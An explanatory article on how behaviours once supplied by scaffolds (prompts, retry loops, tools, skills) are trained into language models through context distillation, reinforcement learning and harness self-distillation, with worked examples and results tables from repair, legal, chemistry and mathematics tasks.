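# How scaffold functions are trained into AI models, and what that means for claims about model limits

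## What a scaffold does and what it means for a model to absorb it

A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around a language model that shapes its work at run time. It includes the model's prompts, the loop that calls it repeatedly, the tools it can use, the system that fetches documents, its stored notes and its permissions. In 2022 and 2023, developers wrote scaffolds to get models to reason step by step, search the web or review their drafts, which models seldom did unprompted. Developers have since trained models to do many of these things, and engineers have been deleting the scaffold code that used to elicit them. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, describes this as models absorbing the harness into their weights. Whether that description fits a given case depends on what exactly moved from the scaffold into the model, and judging this requires a rough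 picture of what a model does on its own.

### What the model computes by itself

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Training sets these strengths, which are numbers called weights. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer transforms the numbers it gets from the layer below. Most leading models use a design called the transformer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that the transformer's attention mechanism helps the network focus on the parts of the input that matter most.

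One run through all the layers is a forward pass. It produces a probability for every possible next token, and the program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Lin, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in a survey of scaffolded models, write the probability of a whole answer as a product of these single steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_N | x, y₁, …, y_N₋₁)

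Here x is the prompt and y₁ to y_N are the tokens of the answer. The number of layers limits how many sequential steps of computation the model can do in a single pass. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to write some of its work out as tokens, which later passes can read.

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across a large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the prediction is wrong. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then makes it usable, partly by having it imitate example answers and partly by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score came from a second model trained on human rankings of answers for the first ChatGPT, but it can also come from checking whether the answer is right in mathematics and code.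 The *International AI Safety Report* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone.

A model's weights don't change in ordinary use, so anything it should take into account about the current task has to be in the text it is given. The context window is the amount of text it can attend to at once. A task that needs more text than fits in the window requires outside help. A scaffold can summarise the older text so that the session can continue, which engineers call compaction, or it can clear the window and start a new session from a handoff note.

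A bare model is the trained model with a plain prompt and no scaffold. The meaning of "bare" shifts over time, since a 2026 model with a plain prompt does things that a 2023 model did only when a program drove it. Researchers also use the word loosely. The SWE-bench team, which maintains a well-known test of how well models fix software issues, advertises a leaderboard with "no special scaffold structure", yet every model on it gets a command shell and a loop. This setup is better called a bare loop, or a minimal scaffold.

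Definitions of a scaffold also differ in how much they include. AISafety.info counts code built around a model but excludes anything that alters the model's internals, such as further training. Lin and colleagues also exclude methods that sample many answers and pick one, because no tool responds along the way. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, include any algorithm that can call the model. This broad definition is the useful one here because choosing among several drafts is work done outside the model, and later training might move that work into the model, as it might with a tool-using routine.

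### One bug, three years apart

Xia and Zhang (2023), in *Keep the Conversation Going*, built a program called ChatRepair that fixes Java bugs by exchanging messages with an early version of ChatGPT. In their running example, a function returns the wrong kind of object and a test fails. ChatRepair cuts out the faulty line, whose location the experimenters supplied. It builds a prompt from the surrounding code, the removed line, an earlier fix from the same project, the name of the failing test, the test code that triggers the failure and the error message. The model sends back one line. ChatRepair inserts it, but the code doesn't compile because the line mentions a symbol that does not exist. ChatRepair adds that error to the prompt and prompts the model again. The second line compiles but still fails the original test, so ChatRepair sends the model that result too. The third line passes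 every test.

If it had failed, ChatRepair would have discarded the conversation and started over, because the context window was small. ChatRepair allowed three exchanges per conversation and up to 200 attempts for a bug of this size. After a success, it asked for alternative patches, since a patch can pass the tests and still be wrong. It fixed 162 of 337 bugs at 42 cents each. The same model, sampled without the test messages or the conversation, fixed 57 fewer. That difference is the scaffold gain, the score with the scaffold minus the score without it or with a thinner one.

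Throughout, the model's only job was to write replacement code. By contrast, mini-SWE-agent, a loop of about 100 lines of Python from the SWE-agent team at Princeton and Stanford, gives the model a description of the problem, runs whatever shell command the model writes, appends the output to the text and repeats. A 2026 model given the Java bug this way would not be told which line was faulty or be given a selected error message. It would typically search the files for the function, run the failing test, edit the code, run the test again, read the compiler's error and edit once more. According to the documentation for EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, the model ends such a session by printing an agreed marker followed by its patch.

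| Step | ChatRepair, 2023 | Bare loop, 2026 | Did it move into the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the faulty code | Experimenters supply it | Model searches the files | Yes |
| Choose which test output to read | Program | Model | Yes |
| Write the patch | Model | Model | Already there |
| Decide to run the tests | Program, after every patch | Model | Yes |
| Compile the code and run the tests | Program | Shell, outside the model | No |
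| Decide whether to retry or stop | Program's counters | Model, within a limit on steps | Mostly |
| Keep the history | Program | Program | No |

The main function that has moved from scaffolds into models is control over the next step. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair*, sort 66 repair systems partly by whether a designer's script or the model picks the next step. Two people coding the systems independently agreed on 64 of the 66 control labels, so readers can usually tell from a system's description which kind it is.

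The SWE-agent team put a lot of effort into special tools and interfaces in 2024, and a year later judged much of it unnecessary. Using the 100-line loop, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, resolved 74% of the 500 human-screened issues in SWE-bench Verified. But the loop itself still helps. The documentation for OpenJarvis, a software project with its own version of the loop, puts success at roughly 30% when a model has to write a patch without exploring the code or running tests, and roughly 77% for frontier models that can do both. These figures are rounded and may come from different models, but those two factors alone probably don't explain so large a gap.

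### Three forms of absorption

A model has absorbed a scaffold component when it does, without the component, what earlier models needed the component to do. This definition applies however the newer model does it, and there are at least three ways.

The most familiar way for a model to absorb a scaffold is to write the extra steps unprompted. In 2022, a user could improve a model's arithmetic by telling it to think step by step. Reasoning models now write this chain of thought, the intermediate working before an answer, without being told to. The extra tokens still take time and money to generate.

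Tool calls are different because part of the work can never happen in the network. As loafengr points out in *Prompting, Scaffolding, Post-Training*, a model cannot run a web search or a Python script, but it can learn when to request one. Usually, the prompt lists the available tools with their names and parameters, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and an outside program carries it out and appends the result. The model absorbs the choice of tool, the timing and the arguments.

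Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes letting Claude write code that calls several tools and passes on only the output worth reading. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when it could filter its own tool results this way. The model decided what to keep, but the code that did the filtering still ran outside it.

The third possibility is that the work happens inside the forward pass and leaves no visible steps. A model that once had to write out a multiplication might simply give the product. There is much less evidence for this, partly because there are no written steps to examine. The clearest result is a theoretical limit from Gai and colleagues. The task is to decide whether any route leads from one town to another in a network of one-way roads. Their hypothetical base model can only report whether a road joins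 two given towns directly, which is a trivial lookup. A scaffold that records the towns it has visited and repeatedly queries the model about the next one can solve the whole problem. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and a size that grows only polynomially with the problem cannot do this for every map in a single pass, assuming a conjecture that most complexity theorists believe (NL ⊄ TC⁰, roughly that circuits of constant depth cannot solve every problem of this route-finding kind). Adding a chain of thought whose length grows only logarithmically with the map's size does not remove this limit.

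This claim covers maps of any size, so it does not rule out a big network handling the maps anyone cares about. Gai and colleagues also trained small models on records of a scaffold at work. Models the same size as the one inside the scaffold did worse than the scaffolded model, while larger ones matched it. On a separate arithmetic task, a model that learned to write a longer chain of thought matched and then outperformed a scaffolded model with a shorter one. The models trained on search records wrote out their search as text, so those results are more relevant to written steps than to silent ones. Most known cases of absorption are of the two visible kinds, written steps and tool calls.

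### Removing a component and putting it back

To test whether a new model has absorbed a scaffold component, researchers can run the model without the component to see whether its score holds, then put the component back to see whether it still helps. This is more useful than the comparison people often have in mind, which is whether the new model alone does as well as the old model did with the component. Matching the old score is weak evidence of absorption, since the new model may just be better at the whole task.

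Suppose the old model scores A without the component and B with it, and the new model scores C without it and D with it. If C is at least as high as B and D is about the same as C, the result is consistent with absorption. If C is higher than B but D is well above C, the new model is stronger but still benefits from the component.

It helps to write down beforehand what the component is for. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani pairs each component with a behaviour, such as a file system with lasting work and compaction with performance over long contexts. An engineer at Anthropic starts from the similar principle that every component "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". The engineer had built a scaffold in which a planner, a generator and an evaluator, all Claude models, produced whole applications over several hours. In a first attempt to simplify the scaffold,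 many components were removed at once. Performance fell, and it was unclear which components had mattered.

Removing one component at a time worked better. With Claude Opus 4.6, the scaffold no longer had to divide the work into short sprints, and the generator worked coherently for over two hours without them. The planner had to stay, because without it the model started building straight away and produced a thinner application. The evaluator was unnecessary for work the model already did reliably, but on harder work it still caught faults such as a record button that didn't record. With the same model, a component can apparently be redundant for one task and necessary for another. These findings rest on one engineer's judgement of a few long builds, without scores.

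In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested scaffolds on agents that had up to 24 hours for each of several machine-learning competitions. Older scaffolds have the model write a complete script, then run it and send back the errors. The largest improvement they measured came from giving the model a session in which it could run code directly. They then tested adding other scaffolding back. One long session won more medals than any of four schemes in which an outside program arranged shorter sessions into a search. Adding helper agents or parallel copies to the long session brought no significant gain, and three copies that sent each other messages did worse, winning medals in 33.3% of runs against 55.7% for the long session alone. The uncertainty on the 55.7% figure is around seven percentage points either way, so the tests could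 have missed a modest benefit from some of the additions.

Components also interact, so the effect of removing just one is hard to interpret. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) found that removing either the ledger or the file of lessons from a scaffold around a 9-billion-parameter model lowered the score, yet adding the ledger alone to the bare model made no measurable improvement. With a 4-billion-parameter model, removing a check on when the agent may finish did not lower the score on development tasks, but lowered it by 0.077 on tasks held back for testing. Removing a component can also raise costs without changing the score. *SHarP* (2026), a study of pruning scaffolds, gives the example of a module that recognises when a task is complete. Without it, the agent may keep calling the model after the work is done.

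The harder problem is that the newer model may be better for other reasons, which confounds the test. Suppose ChatRepair's retry loop is wrapped around a model that nearly always writes the right patch on the first try. Removing the loop doesn't lower the repair rate and restoring it doesn't raise it, so the model passes both halves of the test. The model no longer needs the loop for those bugs, but it may still be very bad at recovering from a failed patch, which is what the loop was for.

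One remedy is to use tasks hard enough that first attempts fail, and to read the transcripts. Brilliantov and colleagues did this and found that the agent in the long session searched without an outside program directing it. It kept proposing comparatively rare techniques throughout the run, though it concentrated more on raising its score towards the end. Another remedy is to compare closely related models. The final DeepSeek V4 models gained more from direct access to a shell than their Preview versions had, which suggests training in tool use, although the two releases may differ in other respects.

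The most controlled comparison uses a single model, before and after it is trained inside the scaffold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one such approach, Harness-Zero, in which a model trained with a specialised scaffold and then run with only a generic one could outperform the original model running with the specialised scaffold. But the training may have taught the model the task as well as the scaffold's functions. Separating the two effects would require running the trained model with the specialised scaffold again to see how much the scaffold still adds.

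## How a scaffold's behaviour is trained into the weights

To train a scaffold's behaviour into a model, developers usually collect what a model writes with the scaffold, then adjust the weights until a model writes much the same without it. The published methods differ mainly in which outputs they use as the target and how they handle the parts that only make sense when the scaffold is present.

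### Context distillation

A fixed prompt is one of the simplest scaffolds. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) used one made of fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt improved the model's behaviour, but it had to precede every request and took up space in the context window. Fine-tuning the model on the prompt's text would not have the same effect. For example, a model that reads a list of the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list only learns that such lists are common, and doesn't expect a new text to begin with 64.

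They instead trained the model to reproduce its own prompted predictions, a technique they called context distillation. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one model's predicted probabilities for each next token are from the other's. It is zero when the predictions are identical. After training, the developers drop the prompt.

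*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, gives the practical steps. The researchers put the prompt in front of many passages of text. Half came from the pretraining data and half from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, with the question as the user's turn and a top-rated answer as the assistant's. The researchers ran a pretrained model with 52 billion parameters on each passage and stored its 50 most likely tokens, with their probabilities, at every position after the prompt. They then trained models of several sizes to match these probabilities without the prompt. The distilled model may be slightly worse than the prompted one. In the 2021 experiments, people comparing the two in conversation preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence of a loss.

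Anthropic published this recipe in detail, including the learning rate. The companies that make the leading models now publish little about their post-training, so outsiders mostly can't tell which of the methods below they use. Most of the detailed evidence comes from university and company researchers working with open models of 8 to 72 billion parameters.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, extended the technique from prompts to written working. The teacher and the student start as the same model. For a task x, the teacher gets a detailed prompt, T_teacher(x), and writes a response y, which may include intermediate steps. A function f keeps only the final answer. The student gets a shorter prompt, and training increases

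E[ log p_θ( f(y) | T_student(x) ) ]

which is the average log-probability that the student gives the teacher's answer straight away. Both the instructions and the working can disappear. In a test on ten language tasks, the teacher scored 43.4 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. The student, with no instructions at all, scored 9.0 before training and 34.7 after. Much of that gain is probably just learning which task to do, since nothing in the student's prompt told it. The more interesting result is that they also trained a model to do eight-digit addition without writing out the steps, which is a case of the silent kind of absorption.

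In 2024, Yu and colleagues at Meta applied the same idea to several slow prompting procedures, such as having a model rephrase a question before answering it. They called this System 2 distillation, after the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking. The model answers many questions using the slow procedure. The developers then discard the intermediate text and train the model to give the final answers directly. The method worked for some procedures but not for mathematics problems that needed a chain of thought.

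### Retraining on successful attempts

STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, trains a model to write out its reasoning. It starts with questions whose answers are known and a few worked examples in the prompt. The model writes out its reasoning for each question, and the developers discard the attempts that end in a wrong answer. For those questions, the model tries again with the right answer as a hint, which the developers leave out of the training text. Fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to produce the reasoning that led to right answers, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. After training, the model still writes out its reasoning without the worked examples in its prompt.

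Developers can do the same with agents by running a model in its ordinary scaffold and fine-tuning it on the sessions that succeed. This may not achieve much by itself. *EvoIn* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried it as a control, using a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's open Qwen family in a scaffold for searching and reading long documents. After fine-tuning on 12,035 successful sessions, the model's pass rate rose from 36.0% to 37.8% on the kinds of task it had trained on. On six other benchmarks, it fell from 19.0% to 18.4%. This was a single round, whereas STaR runs several, but the result makes sense because successful sessions from an unchanged scaffold mostly contain things the model already does. A larger gain needs sessions that contain something new.

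### Reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes

New behaviour can also come from trial and error. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, the inputs are tasks and a program that can check the result. The model makes a group of attempts at each task, often eight, and each attempt i gets a reward R_i, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its advantage is its reward relative to the group:

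A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then increases

the average over all tokens of min( ρA_i , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i )

where ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the attempt. In effect, every token in a successful attempt becomes more likely and every token in a failed one less likely. The clipping stops a single update from going too far. Some versions add a KL penalty that keeps the model close to where it started.

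The model can learn a good procedure without being shown one. If attempts that include a check of the work succeed more often, training makes checking more common, whether or not a scaffold ever included an instruction to check. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were trained in broadly this way. The main weakness of this training is that the model learns nothing from a task when every attempt in a group fails, because all the advantages are then zero.

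A temporary scaffold can help with those tasks. *SkillScaffold* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on simulated household, shopping, science and customer-service tasks. For each task, the model first makes four attempts without help. It then reads the results and writes four candidate "skills", which are short procedures for the task. The training program scores each skill by how much adding it to the prompt raises the probability of the successful attempts and lowers that of the failed ones. If the best score is positive, the model makes four more attempts with that skill in the prompt. Otherwise, it makes four more without a skill. All eight attempts go into one GRPO group. A separate reward trains the model to write better skills. At test time, the model gets no skills.

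The trained model succeeded on 94.8% of tasks in ALFWorld, the household environment, compared with 85.6% for plain GRPO. On WebShop, the shopping environment, it succeeded on 45.1%, compared with 36.5% for GRPO and 40.8% for a different form of reinforcement learning without skills. It beat GRPO by 4.2 points on the science tasks and 3.4 points on the customer-service tasks. When Zhong and colleagues trained the model to write skills but never put them in its prompt, it still reached 90.3% on ALFWorld and 41.5% on WebShop. Only about half of the advantage over GRPO in those two environments therefore depends on the model having worked with the skills.

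They also retested the model later, without skills, on training tasks where skills had helped early on. Success rose by 16.6 to 65.0 percentage points, depending on the environment. They present this as evidence that the model had internalised the skills, but plain reinforcement learning would also have raised success over that period, and they don't compare the two on the same tasks. Training with skills in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model can manage without them. Evolving-RL, a rival method, scored 41.8% on WebShop with its skills and 27.7% without them.

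### On-policy harness self-distillation, worked through

GRPO gives one number for a whole attempt. Distillation gives a target for every token, but the student usually learns from text that the teacher wrote, and may never see how to recover from its own mistakes. Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, combined the two by having the student write the text and a scaffolded teacher mark it token by token. They trained Qwen3-8B on tasks that included predicting the charge, out of 215 possibilities, from a description of a criminal case in Chinese.

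The scaffold for this task keeps a bank of past cases with their correct charges. It finds the five most similar to the new case and puts them in the prompt, and the model drafts a charge. The scaffold then finds five cases with the same charge as the draft and five similar ones with other charges. The model gives a final answer with all of these cases in its prompt.

At each training step, the student sees only the new case and writes its reasoning and answer. Meanwhile the scaffold runs on the same case and assembles its final prompt, including the draft and the retrieved cases. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original Qwen3-8B. It reads the scaffold's prompt followed by the student's own text, and at every position it produces probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

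L(θ) = E[ (1/|ŷ|) Σₙ KL( p_T(· | C, ŷ_<n) ‖ p_θ(· | x, ŷ_<n) ) ]

In this formula, x is the case, ŷ is the text the student generated, ŷ_<n is the part of that text before token n, and C is the scaffold's final prompt. The teacher, p_T, and the student, p_θ, each predict the next token after the same words, but only the teacher has the retrieved cases. Suppose the student has generated "the charge is" and gives theft a probability of 0.7 and fraud 0.2, while the teacher gives theft 0.2 and fraud 0.7. The update raises the probability the student gives to fraud at that point.

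Zhao and colleagues call this a reverse-KL objective, but their formula puts the teacher first, which is normally called forward KL. Forward KL mainly penalises the student for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, while reverse KL, KL(student ‖ teacher), mainly penalises it for giving too much probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Both are minimised when student and teacher agree, but a small student that can't match the teacher everywhere will learn a different approximation under each.

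After training, the student runs without the case bank, the retrieval step, the drafting step or the teacher. Zhao and colleagues tested the student on LawBench, a Chinese legal benchmark. They trained and tested a second student on sorting chemical reactions from US patents (USPTO) into ten types.

| Qwen3-8B | LawBench (F1, %) | USPTO reaction types (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no scaffold | 55.3 | 30.1 |
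| Untrained, with scaffold | 60.2 | 79.0 |
| Trained with GRPO, no scaffold | 62.4 | 90.0 |
| Distilled from a teacher given the correct answer, no scaffold | 64.3 | 88.0 |
| Distilled from the scaffold, no scaffold | 69.5 | 90.8 |
| Distilled from the scaffold, scaffold reattached | 68.4 | 83.6 |

The USPTO column is weak evidence of absorption, because most of the gain came from training on 10,000 labelled examples, which either method could use. Plain reinforcement learning with no scaffold (the GRPO row) took the model from 30.1% to 90.0%. Distilling the scaffold added 0.8 points to that, but each figure is the best of about twenty evaluations during a single training run, so a difference that small means very little.

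LawBench is better evidence. The distilled model scored 7.1 points higher than the model trained with GRPO, and 5.3 higher than a model whose teacher saw the correct answer instead of the scaffold's prompt. Its lead over the untrained model with the scaffold is harder to interpret, because the two had different information. During training, the scaffold's bank held labelled training cases, and the distilled model learned from them indirectly. Before testing the untrained model, the researchers emptied the bank, and they refilled it only with earlier test questions.

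The student learned from the scaffold to cite past cases. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o read samples of 40 reasoning traces and mark those that cited a specific past case. Late in training, 97.5% of the distilled model's LawBench traces did so, against 5.0% for the GRPO model, even though neither had any past cases in its prompt. The student no longer had the scaffold's bank of cases, so the ones it cites may not be real. On USPTO, 90.0% of its traces cited a past case, but the GRPO model scored almost as well without this habit. Evidently, a model can learn a scaffold's way of working without that being the reason its score improved.

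Reattaching the scaffold lowered the distilled model's score by 1.1 points on LawBench and 7.2 on USPTO. One LawBench case involves a man who died of a heart attack brought on by a fight, where the correct charge is negligent homicide. Without the scaffold, the model weighed negligent homicide against intentional injury and named both. When the scaffold was reattached, all five cases it retrieved involved intentional injury, and the model's reasoning no longer included negligent homicide. As with ChatRepair's retry loop, the scaffold may have stopped helping only because the model got better at the task. Testing the GRPO model with the scaffold attached would help settle this, but Zhao and colleagues report no such test.

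A repeat of the experiment on competition mathematics used a scaffold that writes a plan before solving the problem. During training, the planner could see the reference solution. The distilled model solved 69.5% of problems in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, and adding the scaffold back made almost no difference. The largest gap, 8.3 points, was on a set of 30 problems, so it amounts to two or three problems.

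The approach also works outside language models. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation*, used it on an image generator whose scaffold rewrites the user's request, inspects the picture and tries again. The teacher received the rewritten request, while the student received only the original. The generator's average score without the scaffold rose from 60.5 to 65.1. The training transfers only what the scaffold puts into the prompt, so inspecting several pictures and choosing the best one remains outside the generator.

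### Taking the scaffold out of the training text

Agents are harder to distil because their transcripts are full of references to the scaffold. If a model trains on a session in which the agent begins by following an instruction in the system prompt, it may learn to cite that instruction when it isn't there. Two methods from 2026 edit the transcripts before training.

In *EvoIn*, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, reads the Qwen model's failures and proposes changes to the scaffold, such as a rule to check a document's length before deciding whether to read or search it. After ten rounds with three candidates each, the researchers keep the scaffold that scores best on a development set. Qwen then works through the training tasks inside it, and the researchers keep only the fully correct sessions. Another model, GLM-5.2, rewrites each session to keep the useful decisions and remove references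 to special instructions and tools. A program replays the result in the original scaffold to confirm that every step still works. Finally, the researchers use ordinary fine-tuning to make Qwen more likely to produce the rewritten text, then discard the improved scaffold.

| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in its original scaffold | Pass rate, trained task types | Pass rate, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 36.0% | 19.0% |
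| Trained on successes from the original scaffold | 37.8% | 18.4% |
| Trained on successes from the improved scaffold, unedited | 45.0% | 19.7% |
| Trained on the same kind of sessions, rewritten | 46.8% | 28.2% |

The improved scaffold accounts for most of the gain on familiar tasks, while rewriting the sessions accounts for nearly all of the gain on unfamiliar ones. On one unfamiliar question, the model trained on unedited sessions generated the phrase "structural probe as mandated in step 0", called a tool that didn't exist and ran out of turns. It ran out of turns on 19.4% of the questions in the other benchmarks, against 6.1% for the model trained on rewritten sessions. Testing only on familiar tasks would not have shown this difference.

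The outside models also mattered. When Qwen proposed the scaffold changes and did the rewriting itself, it kept 56% of the gain on familiar tasks and none on the others, though it had only about half as many training sessions. The full method raised the scores of Gemma-4-31B, a Google model that started higher, by 3.4 points on familiar tasks and 1.0 on the others.

In *SkillCore*, Liu, Ai and colleagues (2026) started from 3.35 million real user sessions. A skill here is a package of instructions and files that an agent can load when needed. Only 3.2% of the sessions contained a successful load followed by further work, so most users were getting no benefit from the skills. Claude Opus 4.8 picked out good sessions in which the skill was a general procedure, such as how to debug. It then removed the call that loaded the skill, the document the call returned, any remarks about the skill and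 any later access to its files, but kept the agent's other work. This left about 10,000 sessions for fine-tuning.

Training on the same sessions with the skills left in directly tests the effect of the editing. A judge model rated continuations of unfinished tasks from 1 to 5, with the skill's content withheld. Training on edited sessions raised Qwen3-8B's score by 1.23 points, compared with 0.42 for unedited sessions. For a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, edited sessions raised the score by 0.45 and unedited sessions lowered it by 0.37. Models trained on unedited sessions also kept trying to load skills. The smaller model did so in 44.5% of tests, compared with 2.6% when trained on edited sessions.

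However, a model still has to load some skills, because they contain private information or connections to particular systems. After training only on edited sessions, the larger model loaded them in 7.0% of the cases that called for it, down from 65.4%. Mixing in some sessions with their skill calls intact brought the rate back to 65.8%, but cut the model's improvement in quality from 16.0% to 7.3%. SkillCore's headline improvements, 54.4% for the smaller model and 24.8% for the larger, come from models trained only on edited sessions, so they don't apply to the models that kept their ability to load skills. Claude Opus 4.8 both edited the sessions and judged the results, and the test continuations lasted at most three turns.

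### Correcting the student as it works

Harness-Zero, the method that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes, corrects the model's actions during the session instead of rewriting whole transcripts. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) first developed a specialised scaffold for each of three kinds of work: spreadsheets, tasks across several apps, and working out which chemicals could produce a given molecule. They then ran Qwen3.5-9B in a minimal scaffold with only a command shell. Before each action took effect, a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared it with the specialised scaffold's guidance and either let it through or made the smallest correction that would fix it. Every correction had to be possible in the minimal scaffold. Finally, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the accepted actions and removed the reviewer and its guidance.

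Training raised average success in the minimal scaffold from 23.3% to 44.3%, a gain much too large to be chance. The untrained model scored 41.7% with the specialised scaffolds attached, but the trained model's small lead over that score could be chance, because the tests were single runs on groups of 100 tasks or fewer. The trained model beat the scaffolded one on spreadsheets and apps, where the scaffolds mostly supplied routines for inspecting and checking. On chemistry it reached 30%, short of the scaffolded model's 38%, because that scaffold also supplied knowledge of reactions and code for validating molecules.

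To see what had carried over, Ye and colleagues identified 28 behaviours, such as inspecting a workbook before editing it. For each one, they took the test tasks on which the untrained model showed the behaviour only with the specialised scaffold. The trained model showed it without the scaffold on 82.3% of those tasks, averaged across behaviours. The rates ranged from 40% for fetching every page of a long list of results to 100% for several of the spreadsheet and chemistry checks. The untrained model scores zero because the researchers chose tasks on which it hadn't shown the behaviour without the scaffold. It would probably show some of the behaviours if it tried again, so 82.3% somewhat overstates what training added.

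GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the student, so the student may have learned from it and not from the scaffold. On the chemistry task, Ye and colleagues trained the same student separately on sessions from six sources and tested each version in the minimal scaffold.

| Source of the 500 training sessions | Success after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in the minimal scaffold | 12% |
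| GPT-5.6 Sol in the specialised scaffold | 3% |
| Student in the specialised scaffold | 12% |
| Student, corrected without guidance | 11% |
| Student, corrected by a reviewer who had the answers | 15% |
| Student, corrected using the specialised scaffold's guidance | 30% |

Neither the stronger model nor the scaffold was enough alone. Imitating GPT-5.6 Sol's sessions in the specialised scaffold made the student worse, because the student kept calling tools it no longer had. Corrections from a reviewer that had the answers produced sessions that were right 98.6% of the time, but the student learned little from them, probably because the corrections were shortcuts to particular answers. The student improved when the reviewer used the scaffold's guidance, but the reviewer had to be capable enough to translate that guidance into actions the student could take. Ye and colleagues found that weaker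 reviewers could do harm. In chemistry at least, the student acquired the scaffold's behaviour with substantial help from a better model, so the result doesn't show that a model can absorb its own scaffold unaided.

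## Step-by-step reasoning: from prompt to trained habit

In 2021, a large language model could often write a short program but could rarely predict what the program would output. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) attributed this partly to models being made to answer in a single forward pass, however hard the problem. They gave the model a "scratchpad", which is space to write intermediate results before the answer. To add 29 and 57, the model first writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. With four worked examples in the prompt, a 137-billion-parameter model evaluated 20.1% of polynomials correctly with a scratchpad and 8.8% without one. Fine-tuning a smaller model to use a scratchpad also helped, so developers knew from the start that they could get a model to write out its steps through either prompting or training.

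Prompting was easier, and for a few years it was the usual method. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used prompts with eight worked examples, with the reasoning written in ordinary sentences. This more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Models much below 100 billion parameters didn't benefit, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Wei and colleagues also tried having the model write a row of dots instead of the steps, or give its reasoning after the answer. Neither did better than ordinary prompting, so the model needed to write actual steps before its answer.

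Kojima (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added only "Let's think step by step" before the answer. This improved results on arithmetic, logic and date problems, which Kojima took as a hint that the models had untapped abilities. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, combined results from more than 100 papers and found that step-by-step reasoning produced large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

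### Learning to reason without the prompt

After reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) wrote long chains of thought without being told to. DeepSeek also applied this training directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on examples of reasoning. In most such runs, it is hard to tell how much the model learned during reinforcement learning, because its pretraining text may already have included reasoning written by other models.

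Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, describes a training run designed to avoid this. The company used no synthetic text in pretraining and tried to remove AI-generated text from the data it collected. Reinforcement learning began from a checkpoint that had not been trained on any reasoning traces, although the textbooks and papers in its training data presumably included many solutions worked out by people.

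The run started with a scaffold, a prompt taken from DeepSeek-R1. It describes an assistant that thinks a problem through before answering and ends with the tag that opens the thinking section, so whatever the model writes next counts as reasoning. For each problem, the model made 16 attempts. The training program dropped the problem if none succeeded or if more than 80% did. Otherwise, the model went on to 128 attempts, and the program applied a version of GRPO to them. A length penalty, heavier on easy problems, discouraged padding. The length limit on each attempt began at about 8,000 tokens and doubled in stages to 128,000.

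The researchers then used self-distillation to remove the prompt. They collected about a million reasoning traces from the run, put them into the ordinary chat format and fine-tuned an earlier checkpoint on them. They then resumed reinforcement learning from the fine-tuned model, without the prompt. The finished model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. Traces that ended in wrong answers were about as useful for fine-tuning as those that ended in right ones. This suggests that self-distillation mostly transferred a way of working, as when Zhao and colleagues' student model learned the habit of citing past cases.

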